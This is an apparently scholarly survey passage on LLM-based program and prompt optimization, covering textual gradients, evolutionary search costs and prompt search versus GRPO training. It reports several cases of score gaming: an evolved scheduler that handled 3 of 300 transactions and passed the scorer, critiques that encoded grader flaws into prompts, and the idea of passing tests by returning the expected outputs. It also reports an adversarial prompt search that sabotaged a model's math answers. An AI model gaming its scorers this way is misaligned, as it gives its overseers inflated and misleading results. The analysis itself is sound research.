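A fixed starting program can limit independent sampling, as it may have done in OPRO's comparison with a single batch of 50 instructions. The same caveat applies to the comparisons by Assumpção and colleagues and by Beck and colleagues. A plain task description might have given more varied samples. These tests also count proposals or model calls, although a call with past programs in its prompt usually takes more compute.

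### The price of a proposal

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use over 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. With gpt-5-mini, a proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens across systems and tasks, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. The evolutionary prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, and both grow during a run. On average, one proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples. When the chance of success per sample is small, feedback therefore has to raise it about sixfold to match independent sampling with the same number of tokens.

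The table shows how far the best evolved score exceeded the best score from independent sampling, as a range over the three systems. Cloudcast is a planner for sending data between cloud regions, and PRISM is a scheduler for serving language models.

| Task | gpt-5-mini, equal proposals | gpt-5-mini, equal tokens | Another model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
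| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With gpt-5-mini, most of evolution's margins over independent sampling were already small at equal numbers of proposals, and counting tokens instead reduced the average margin only from 9% to 7%. These figures support a narrower claim than Oved and colleagues' conclusion that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how the budget is counted. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution.

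A small percentage can still matter, too. AlphaEvolve's record for 26 circles was less than 0.1% better than the previous one.

Checking the programs changed the comparison much more than counting tokens did. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's best program initially scored about five times as high as the best independent sample, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, which the scorer accepted. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs, the advantage fell to 2%. Since the initial lead was fivefold, none of the independent samples in the comparison contained an exploit that raised the score as much.

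Oved and colleagues suggest that feedback helps on the Heilbronn problem because a good arrangement can keep improving through a long series of edits. On the other four tasks, a fresh sample from gpt-5-mini was almost as good and much cheaper. But the right-hand column shows that the benefit also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, evolution was at most 5% ahead with gpt-5-mini and more than 50% ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash, even after Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs and gave both methods the same number of tokens.

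## Written critiques in place of gradients

Past programs and their scores don't show a language model why one program scored higher than another. A program that passes seven of ten tests scores 0.7 whichever three it fails, and there are 120 possible sets of three. A list of the failed tests with their error messages would rule out most of the possible causes, and a correct explanation of the cause could make the fix clear. Several systems therefore give the proposer a written critique of a candidate as well as its score. Their designers call this critique a textual gradient, after the gradients used to train neural networks.

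### Critique, edit and select

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced the idea with a system called ProTeGi. It improves the prompts that a language model uses to classify text. One round works like this:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the ones the model gets wrong.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of these errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them. Each reason is a critique.
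3. For each critique, have the model rewrite the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Have the model paraphrase each rewritten prompt twice, to try other wordings.
5. Pick eight of the new prompts at random, score them, and keep the best.

From the second round on, the search does this for four parent prompts at once and keeps the best four of all their offspring, a method called beam search. To save scorer calls, it tests promising prompts on more examples than weak ones, using a bandit rule similar to the one ShinkaEvolve uses to choose models.

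Some critiques are wrong. One starting prompt was for detecting jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get around an AI system's protections. The model had missed an attack disguised as a question about child grooming for a school project. According to the critique, the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks. The rewritten prompt was for detecting messages related to child grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi doesn't check critiques, so it relies on the scorer to give a prompt like this a low score.

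Pryzant and colleagues compared ProTeGi with a search that generated the same number of new prompts, but only by paraphrasing. The table shows average accuracy over 12 runs.

| Task | ProTeGi | Paraphrasing only |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 95% | 94% |
| Sarcasm in Arabic | 87% | 86% |
| Jailbreak attacks | 81% | 76% |
| False political statements | 64% | 62% |

ProTeGi did better on every task, but by a large margin only on the jailbreak task. It also had an advantage besides its critiques, because its rewrites could change the prompt's meaning and the paraphrases could not. Perhaps any search that could change the meaning would have done as well, even without critiques.

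The way ProTeGi divided its scorer calls mattered at least as much. On the jailbreak task, with 50 calls per prompt, the bandit rule led to a final F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got an equal share. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms.)

### Passing critiques back through a pipeline

ProTeGi improves one prompt. Many systems chain several model calls together, and a bad final answer could come from any of them. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, a paper that later appeared in *Nature*, handle this case by working backwards from the result. To critique a text x, a language model receives x, the text y that the system produced from it, and the critique of y:

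critique(x) = LLM(x, y, critique(y))

Suppose a shop uses two model calls to handle refund requests. The first summarizes the customer's email, and the second decides based on the summary. On 10 April, a customer writes that a lamp ordered on 1 March arrived on 20 March and has now stopped working. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, and only 21 days have passed, so the customer should get one, but the system refuses. The table shows the critiques in the order TextGrad would produce them.

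| Text | Current version | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | No refund, because 40 days have passed. | The 30 days start at delivery, not at the order date. |
| Second prompt | Approve refunds up to 30 days after delivery. | Tell the model not to use the order date if the delivery date is missing. |
| Summary | The customer ordered a lamp on 1 March. It stopped working on 10 April. | Include the delivery date, which the decision depends on. |
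| First prompt | Summarize the email briefly. | Ask for every date in the email and what happened on it. |

Two more model calls then rewrite the two prompts using their critiques. Changing only the second prompt would not be enough, because the summary would still lack the delivery date. A score of 0 for the wrong decision would not show that the first prompt needed changing. This is the credit assignment problem again, and the critiques are an attempt to solve it.

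If a system uses the same text in several places, TextGrad collects a critique from each. *FlowBot* (2026) also passes critiques backwards. At each step, its language model has to work out how that step's output should change to make the next step perform better.

In one experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, GPT-4o critiqued and rewrote prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task. But the loop kept a new prompt only if it did better on a separate set of problems, so it was also hill climbing on the score. DSPy, which searches for good worked examples to put in the prompt, reached the same 81.1% on GSM8K without critiques, but only 84.9% on the counting task.

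### What a gradient has that a critique lacks

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, and a small program shows how far the metaphor goes. It comes from Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*. The program takes a number x and calculates

a = −2x, y = a + 1, z = a × y

The aim is to make z larger. At x = −1, the values are a = 2, y = 3 and z = 6. Since z = a² + a, a small increase in a raises z at a rate of 2a + 1 = 5. An increase in x changes a at a rate of −2. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

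dz/dx = 5 × (−2) = −10

The minus sign means that lowering x raises z, and the 10 is the rate at which z changes. Lowering x by 0.01 should raise z by about 0.1, and in fact z rises from 6 to 6.1004. If the gradient is not zero, a small enough step in its direction is certain to improve the result.

A critique of the same program might be "Make x more negative." This gives the right direction, but no magnitude and no guarantee. A critique is a hypothesis about why a result was bad, and if it is wrong, as in the jailbreak example, even a very small edit based on it may do harm. *Feedback Descent* (2025), which defends the analogy, concedes that critiques can contradict each other and that a search based on them lacks a convergence guarantee like gradient descent's.

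The differences grow when a system has many steps or many examples. The chain rule is exact over any number of steps, while a chain of critiques needs a new guess at each one. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong in long pipelines. If each critique includes the details of the critiques of later steps, the text can become too long for the model's prompt. If the model shortens the critiques, a precise correction to a loop condition can end up as "improve algorithm efficiency."

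Numerical gradients can also be averaged across examples, and the average becomes more accurate with more examples. TextGrad instead joins its critiques end to end. In a test with batches of 100 examples, *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) found critiques that repeated earlier fixes and partly contradicted earlier advice about how much reasoning to ask for.

A gradient also has a separate value for every adjustable number, while a critique of a long prompt may not show which sentence to change. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) adds a step in which the model first marks the words to edit.

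One advantage of a critique over a gradient is that it can suggest a large change. A gradient guarantees improvement only for sufficiently small steps, and a series of small steps can end at a local optimum. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as a Complementary Optimizer to Gradient Descent*, used ordinary gradients to tune the prompt of an image classifier. Final accuracy differed by up to nine percentage points depending on the random starting point. To address this, they alternated gradient descent with a language model, which used earlier prompts and their scores to propose a new starting point for gradient descent to refine. The language model was given no critiques, but a critique can prompt the same kind of jump, for example by suggesting a different algorithm.

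### Giving the model a record of the run

Trace, the system built by Cheng and colleagues, does without the chain of critiques. It records each step of a run, with its inputs, its output and a short description, and keeps the part of the record that connects the adjustable pieces to the final output. At each round, the optimizer receives a pair

τ = (f, g)

where f is the feedback on the final output and g is the record. For the small program above, f is "Output should be larger," and g lists the three calculations and their current values. A language model reads both in a single prompt and proposes new values for everything adjustable. It has to work out by itself how a change in x would affect z.

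Cheng and colleagues tested the value of the record by hiding it. They generated 30 random numerical problems in which the feedback was always to make the output larger or smaller. With the record, GPT-4 did as well as Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. When the record was hidden, GPT-4 had trouble finding the answer from the same feedback, because it knew which way the output should move but not how the input affected it.

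The record also helped when the model wrote control code for a simulated robot arm. Hiding the record lowered the success rate and made it less stable. A version of OPRO that saw past programs and feedback but no record learned the easiest task early and then got worse. However, this version could propose only one program per step instead of the usual eight.

Trace and TextGrad reached similar accuracy on most of the tasks that Cheng and colleagues used to compare them. Trace was faster because it makes one model call per update, while TextGrad makes more calls as the pipeline grows. On object counting, Trace took 56 minutes and TextGrad took 143. But Trace's record gets longer as the system grows, and all the relevant parts have to fit in one prompt.

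### Do critiques identify the cause?

If critiques work because they explain what went wrong, false information about the errors should make them much less useful. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, with GPT-4 as the critic and Llama-2-70B-chat as the model that used the prompts. In one version of the search, GPT-4 saw Llama's real errors. In the other, they altered Llama's answers, so GPT-4 had to explain mistakes Llama had not made. The two versions found about equally good prompts on three of four tasks, and the version with false errors did slightly worse on the fourth, object counting.

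The critiques were also similar whichever errors they were based on. On object counting, one common complaint was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one object. It made up 20% of critiques based on Llama's real errors, 12% of those based on false errors, and 23% of those based on errors by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 sometimes repeated the complaint even when the prompt already explained how to count "a" and "an." From the second round on, more than half of the critiques of a prompt repeated earlier ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was guessing from its general knowledge of the task instead of diagnosing the errors.

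Their test still used real scores to select prompts, so the search could discard bad advice. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that protection in some experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised a prompt ten times, and the loop accepted every revision without checking its score. The tasks were science questions, arithmetic with invented operations, and puzzles about who is lying. Melcer and colleagues gave the critic correct answers, wrong answers or no answers.

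Wrong answers did not significantly lower the final accuracy on any of the three tasks. With 30 runs per version, each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so large harm is unlikely but small harm is possible. A second set of runs did select prompts by score, but with only five runs per version, the chance of detecting a large effect was 12%, so those results are almost no evidence that wrong answers are harmless.

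Leaving out the answers did lower accuracy on the lying puzzles, which seems odd if wrong answers do no harm. Melcer and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Most useful revisions were general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid giving up and answering "unknown." Even a wrong answer can show the critic that a definite answer is usually expected, and the critic loses that clue when it sees no answer at all.

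Two further results fit this explanation. When Melcer and colleagues continued the search for 100 rounds with consistently wrong answers, it did not find prompts that produced those answers, although a network trained by gradient descent would be expected to learn them. Claude could also improve the prompts for science questions and arithmetic when simply asked to, without seeing any examples. Examples did help on the arithmetic and the puzzles, where critiques based on them did better than the request alone.

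Other experiments also found benefits from feedback that contained little or no correct diagnosis:

- In *iFlip* (2026), a language model repeatedly edited texts to make a classifier change its label. Random feedback did better than no feedback on three of four measures. On the one with the largest difference, the result was 0.672 with random feedback and 0.508 without.
- *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) reversed between 20% and 60% of the outside evaluations used to improve a prompt. Separate feedback on each turn of the conversation, which did not depend on those evaluations, partly made up for the errors.

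Some critiques add useful content to a prompt. Ma and colleagues took prompts that had been revised through one or two rounds of critique and searched for better wordings. On most tasks, the results beat the best wordings of the original prompts. But the first wording of a revised prompt was often poor, and models did not reliably follow new instructions. When Ma and colleagues inserted simple instructions, such as one to include the word "Alright," Llama followed them less than half the time in most rounds, and GPT-3.5 less than 30% of the time. A correct critique can therefore lead to a prompt that scores no better.

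*BenchTrace* (2026) measured separately whether an agent noticed a failure, found the step where it happened and explained the cause. Agents that got all three right were significantly more likely to avoid the failure later. Agents that found the right step but did not explain the cause correctly were less likely to avoid it than the rest. This is a correlation, and failures that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid, but it suggests that a correct diagnosis helps when a model can produce one.

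The models in the studies by Ma and Melcer are now well behind the best available, and a stronger critic might diagnose errors more reliably.

### What errors and failed tests add

*Feedback Descent* defends textual feedback by arguing that a search using only scores slows sharply as the number of possible changes grows, and that even a rough indication of direction can avoid much of the slowdown. To give that indication, the critic needs some evidence of what went wrong, such as an error message that names a line of code. A wrong answer to a math problem provides much less evidence, which may be why Yang and colleagues gained nothing by showing OPRO the problems the model had gotten wrong under earlier instructions.

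The code experiments in TextGrad gave the critic more information. It received each program with its results on a few tests and explained any failures. After five rounds of revision, GPT-4o solved 36% of a set of hard LeetCode programming problems, which have additional hidden tests, compared with 23% in a single attempt. Reflexion, an older system that also uses written reflections on errors, solved 31%. But TextGrad made several times as many model calls as the single attempt, so sampling several independent attempts might have closed some of the gap.

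Removing the evidence is a better test. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) removed structured diagnostic feedback from a search for programs. Performance fell 11% to 31% on four problems, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the system. Without the feedback, the search did little better than choosing candidates at random.

*MoMHa* (2026) comes closest to separating the evidence from the commentary on it. The system improves the code that surrounds a language model, and on one synthetic text-classification task its proposer received three kinds of feedback. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with full records of the runs. Accuracy was probably lowest with the summary because it left out which of several model calls had caused each failure. A result from one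 task could be a fluke, but it agrees with Trace's experiments, where the record of the run made the difference.

Critiques seem to help least when a language model judges its own work without outside evidence. In *ReFlect* (2026), models paused at regular intervals to check their own reasoning. Over 90% of these checks were formulaic statements that everything was on track. The checks changed the answer in one of 60 runs with a Qwen model and none of 60 with a Llama model.

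Better evidence can also come from successful runs. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) builds on GEPA, a method that improves prompts through written reflection, and shows the critic an earlier success on the same task next to the failure, so the critic can look for what changed. *TextualVerifier* (2025) instead checks the critiques themselves. It added a step to TextGrad in which several model calls vote on the reasoning in a critique, and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.4%.

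### When the critique describes the scorer

If the scorer is itself a language model, it can write the critique as well as the score. The critique then describes what the scorer rewards, which may differ from what the designer wants.

Suppose a model grades replies to customers and adds a point for an apology, even when the company has done nothing wrong. A proposer that sees only scores has to compare many replies to find this pattern. If the grader also writes "The reply would be better with an apology," the next reply can include one. This raises its score S by 1 without changing its true value V, so the proxy gap grows by 1 in a single step. In the same critique, the grader might also suggest adding a missing refund date, which would help the customer. The proposer has no sure way to tell which suggestion reflects a flaw in the scorer.

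Melcer and colleagues traced a real case of this kind in the lying puzzles. In some of their runs, a language model graded the answers without seeing the answer key and explained its grades. One puzzle had no definite answer for one of its three characters, but the grader judged all three truthful and gave "unknown" a score of 0. The next critique generalized from this grade to the puzzles as a whole, and the revised prompt told the model never to accept "unknown" too early because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers."

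The claim was false, but it raised accuracy on the test puzzles because the model had been answering "Unknown" too often, and that was rarely the right answer. When the critic worked from the real answer key instead, the prompts usually contained milder advice, such as to try several approaches first, and the model still often gave up. The false instruction is an improvement if the user only wants as many correct answers as possible, but it is an exploit if they need to know when a puzzle has no answer.

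An optimized prompt in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) includes part of the scoring rule, "An empty response scores 0," and tells the model always to give its best guess, even if the question is ambiguous or cut off. This is good advice for a benchmark where blank and wrong answers both score 0, but bad advice for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

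Even a plain list of failed tests contains information about the scorer, often including the expected outputs. A program can pass a test by returning the expected output for that input without solving the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues anticipated this in their code experiments and warned the critic in its prompt that the code would face harder tests later and that passing the visible ones was not enough.

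## How prompted search differs from training a policy

A prompted loop can run for hundreds of steps on scores and critiques, but the model that writes the last candidate has the same weights as when it wrote the first. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change those weights, usually by estimating the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

It then takes a small step in that direction, θ ← θ + η∇J(θ).

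- θ stands for the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average total reward the model earns with them.
- sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is the action the model takes there. When a language model writes an answer, sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and aₜ is the next token.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to that action, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest.
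- A(sₜ, aₜ) is the advantage, the average total reward after this action minus the average over all the actions the model might take in the same situation.
- Σₜ adds up the steps of one run, E averages over many runs, and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose a policy with a single weight θ answers "yes" to a question with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and "no" otherwise. At θ = 0 the two answers are equally likely. "Yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no." The gradient of log π is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no." Multiplying each advantage by its gradient gives 0.25 for both answers, so the average is also 0.25. With a step size of η = 1, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 56%.

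This calculation uses the slope of the policy, which the trainer can compute, but not the slope of the score. The scorer is therefore a black box here, as it is in OPRO.

### One score for a whole answer

In practice the trainer has to estimate the advantage from samples. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *D²Evo* (2026) gives the formula for answer i, with reward rᵢ:

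Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. It applies each answer's advantage to every token in it. A correct answer may contain a false start that the model later fixed, and the update rewards the false start as much as the fix. Over many samples, answers with false starts should succeed less often, so this error tends to average out. GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model.

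*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that during training, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, because every advantage is zero. This happens when four programs all fail, even if each gives a different error message, whereas a prompted loop could still learn from the messages.

### Four differences

| | Policy-gradient training | Prompted search |
|---|---|---|
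| What changes | The model's weights | The text in the prompt and the archive |
| What the run returns | A policy for many situations | Usually one candidate, the best so far |
| How credit assignment works | By calculation, from many scored samples | By the model's guess about which part mattered, which later scores can test |
| What survives | The new weights | The candidate and any saved archive, but an unchanged model |

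Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes a similar comparison and notes that a person can read a revised prompt, compare it with the old version and undo the change, while trained weights are hard to interpret. But a readable change may still have effects that nobody would predict. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, reversed the score in a prompt search to find harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt contained a few pieces of trivia, such as that honey never spoils. Accuracy on competition math problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

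### Which edit raised the score?

Three possible edits to one instruction illustrate the difference in credit assignment. The instruction "Solve the problem" scores 60%. Edit A adds "Work step by step," edit B adds "Check the answer by a second method," and edit C adds "Write the final answer on its own line." With all three edits, the instruction scores 70%. The edits together add 10 points, but the score doesn't show how much each one contributed.

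If the effects simply add up, there are four unknowns, the starting score and the effect of each edit. Four evaluations are enough to separate them:

| Version | Score | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | |
| With A | 68% | +8 |
| With B | 57% | −3 |
| With C | 65% | +5 |

The best version therefore contains A and C and should score 73%. If the edits affect one another, as "together" and "step by step" seem to have done in OPRO's math instructions, finding the best one might require testing all eight combinations.

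A language model can try to skip most of this work. After seeing only the 60% and 70% scores, it might guess from the meaning of the edits that a second method wastes effort, drop B, and reach 73% on the third evaluation. But it might just as plausibly decide that checking always helps and that the formatting line does nothing. It would then drop C and score 65%, which is worse than keeping all three.

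A policy gradient update is calculated from the scores, without any guess about what the edits mean. If a policy includes each edit with a probability of 50%, the average score over the eight combinations is 65%. A sample with all three edits then has an advantage of +5 points (before any scaling), and the update makes all three more likely, including the harmful B. Over many samples, however, versions with B average 63.5% and versions without it average 66.5%, so the probability of B falls. This correction takes many scored samples, especially if each score has a random error of a few points.

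### Where the two methods overlap

If the policy writes a whole candidate as a single action, the average reward becomes

J(θ) = E[S(x)], with x drawn from π

In the one-step case, policy gradients, CMA-ES and OPRO are all forms of black-box search that sample candidates from a distribution, called Dₜ in Doerr's general algorithm. A policy gradient changes Dₜ by updating the model's weights, CMA-ES by updating the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, and OPRO by rewriting the prompt. The methods differ mainly in where they store the information gained from the scores.

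A candidate can also be a policy. Wahi writes the policy that a prompt p creates as

πₚ(y | x) = q₀(y | p, x)

where q₀ is the unchanged language model, x is an input and y is the output. The instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" tells the model how to respond to any math problem, so OPRO's search for it was a search for a policy. A cap set of 512 vectors is only an object. Whether prompted search returns a policy therefore depends on what the user asks it to write.

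Agrawal and colleagues write the problem as a single maximization over the prompts and weights of a system. Their method, GEPA, changes the prompts and keeps the weights fixed, while GRPO in their experiments does the opposite. The system in *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) changes both.

### GEPA against GRPO

GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts for a system that may make several model calls. One round goes as follows:

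1. For each validation example, find the candidates with the highest score on it. Discard any that another candidate dominates, then pick a parent at random, favouring those that lead on many examples.
2. Run the parent on three training examples. Record the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and written feedback such as compiler errors.
3. Choose one of the parent's prompts, taking them in rotation, and have a language model rewrite it in light of this record.
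4. Run the new version on the same three examples. If its score is higher than the parent's, test it on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score. The selection rule in step 1 resembles MAP-Elites, with one cell for each validation example. A prompt that is mediocre on average stays in the pool if it solves an example that the others fail.

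The table compares GEPA and GRPO on the open model Qwen3 8B, using the figures in the current version of the paper. A rollout is one run of the system plus its evaluation. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
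| PUPA, getting outside help without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025, competition math | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks and led by about six points on average. GRPO's six-point win on AIME-2025 is weak evidence for GRPO because six points is fewer than two of the test's 30 problems, although each problem was run five times.

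Agrawal and colleagues also say that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, and it compares the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt with all the rollouts in GRPO's run. Over their full runs, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. The rollout counts also exclude the calls in which a language model rewrites prompts.

GEPA was the better choice for most of these tasks at these budgets. But the comparison doesn't show that changing prompts is better than changing weights, because GEPA also had more information. Both methods received a number for each rollout, but GEPA received written feedback too. Its lead was largest on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback named the documents that the system still had to find.

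Another part of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from how it chooses which candidates to revise. On HotpotQA, HoVer, PUPA and IFBench, GEPA averaged 61.3 and GRPO averaged 51.1. A version of GEPA that always revised its best candidate averaged 54.9, which reduced the lead from 10.2 points to 3.8.

Which weights are trained seems to matter less. In the main comparison, GRPO used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On a simpler version of HoVer, Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights and found a similar gap.

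Other comparisons are less favourable to prompts. Wahi cites a 2026 paper by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive with GRPO, but GRPO did better on some tasks. He suggests separating three possible causes: what behaviour each method can produce, how efficiently it finds that behaviour, and how much information the feedback contains. GEPA's experiments vary all three at once.

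Prompts that GEPA optimizes for one model can also improve another. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts that GEPA had optimized for it directly. A user can't transfer weight updates between these models in the same way.

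### The same loop with and without training

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test of weight updates, because training can be switched off while the rest of the loop stays the same. The loop is like AlphaEvolve's, with one small open model and an archive of up to 10,000 programs. At each step it picks 32 parents, and the model writes 16 responses for each, or 512 in total. When training is on, GRPO also compares the 16 responses to each parent and updates the weights.

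The table shows the average best result over three runs. The longer runs without training took three times as many steps with ProRL-1.5B and about 1.5 times as many with the 8B model, a version of Qwen3 that DeepSeek trained further.

| Problem | Model | With training | Without, same steps | Without, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 1.5B | 2.3498 | 2.0265 | 2.0991 |
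| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 8B | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5B | 1.6412 | 1.6831 | 1.6766 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 8B | 1.5210 | 1.5498 | 1.5491 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 1.5B | 0.4808 | 0.3264 | 0.4920 |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 8B | 0.5696 | 0.5500 | 0.5515 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 8B | 0.9444 | 0.9411 | 0.9418 |

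Training helped in every comparison with the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues say it wins even with fewer steps, which is true of the averages in six of the seven rows. The exception is the smaller model on the Hadamard problem, where the longer run without training had the better average, although training produced the best single run. Counting steps also leaves out the computation used to update the weights, so comparing training with the longer runs is probably fairer.

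Wang and colleagues ran two checks on what the model had learned. One tested whether training had only taught it to write edits in the required format. On the third autocorrelation inequality, they rewarded any properly formatted change, whatever its score. The smaller model then averaged 1.6783, about the same as without training, so the useful signal came from the scores.

In the other check, the model trained as usual, but every attempt started from the original program instead of one from the archive. This did much worse than the full system, and worse even than ThetaEvolve without any training. A small model almost never writes an advanced program in one attempt, so without the archive it rarely gets the high rewards it needs to learn from.

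Training also produced a model that could be reused. Wang and colleagues saved the smaller model partway through its best circle-packing run, then used it in a new search with its weights fixed. It improved faster than the original model and reached a better packing. It also did better on average on problems it had not trained on. A prompted loop can save its archive for another attempt at circle packing, but the archive wouldn't make the model better at a different problem.

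### Training a model to find one solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution it finds. The system, TTT-Discover, uses reinforcement learning, but the policy is just a means of finding that solution. It makes 512 attempts in each of 50 steps and costs about $500 per problem with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

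Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, which is a poor goal for this kind of search. Suppose policy P always scores 0.9, while policy Q scores 1.0 once in ten attempts and 0.5 the rest of the time. P has the better average, 0.9 against 0.55, but only Q will ever find the solution worth 1.0. TTT-Discover instead maximizes

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward of an attempt. A larger β gives more weight to the highest rewards. At β = 30, this formula gives 27.0 for P and 27.7 for Q, so training would favour Q. TTT-Discover adjusts β during the run.

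The system also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them. It chooses starting points by the best result each has led to so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues switched training and the archive on and off separately in runs that wrote a kernel for a graphics processor. Each version made 25,600 attempts. The fastest human-written kernel took 1,371 microseconds.

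| Weight training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | No | 5,329 |
| With TTT-Discover's objective | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| With TTT-Discover's objective | Yes | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions accounts for most of the improvement. Reuse alone cut the runtime by more than 60%, while training alone cut it by less than 2%. Once the model could build on earlier solutions, training with the special objective cut the runtime by another 42%, but training for the average reward barely helped. These are single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Training also did badly in ThetaEvolve's test without an archive.

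Comparisons with other search methods cover more problems. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120b with 25,600 attempts per method. The task in the last row, from biology, is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity.

| Problem | Better | TTT-Discover | OpenEvolve | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap | lower | 0.380876 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50287 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 |
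| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9591 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 |
| Removing noise from blood-cell data | higher | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

TTT-Discover came first on all four, but its lead over OpenEvolve does not isolate the effect of training. The two systems also differ in how they choose earlier solutions to build on, and OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses were cut off at the model's length limit. These cutoffs may be why OpenEvolve lost to independent sampling on the Erdős problem.

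Independent sampling also beat AlphaEvolve's published result of 0.380924 on that problem, so even a record doesn't have to come from feedback.

### Is prompted search reinforcement learning?

Bhan and colleagues' paper on grids of zeros and ones has "reinforced" in its title, although their search never changed a model's weights. They call the score a reward signal and designed it like one. A valid grid scored its number of ones, and that score was doubled if the grid tied the best so far and quadrupled if it beat the best. The paper on Reflexion, an older system that learns from written reflections, has "verbal reinforcement learning" in its title.

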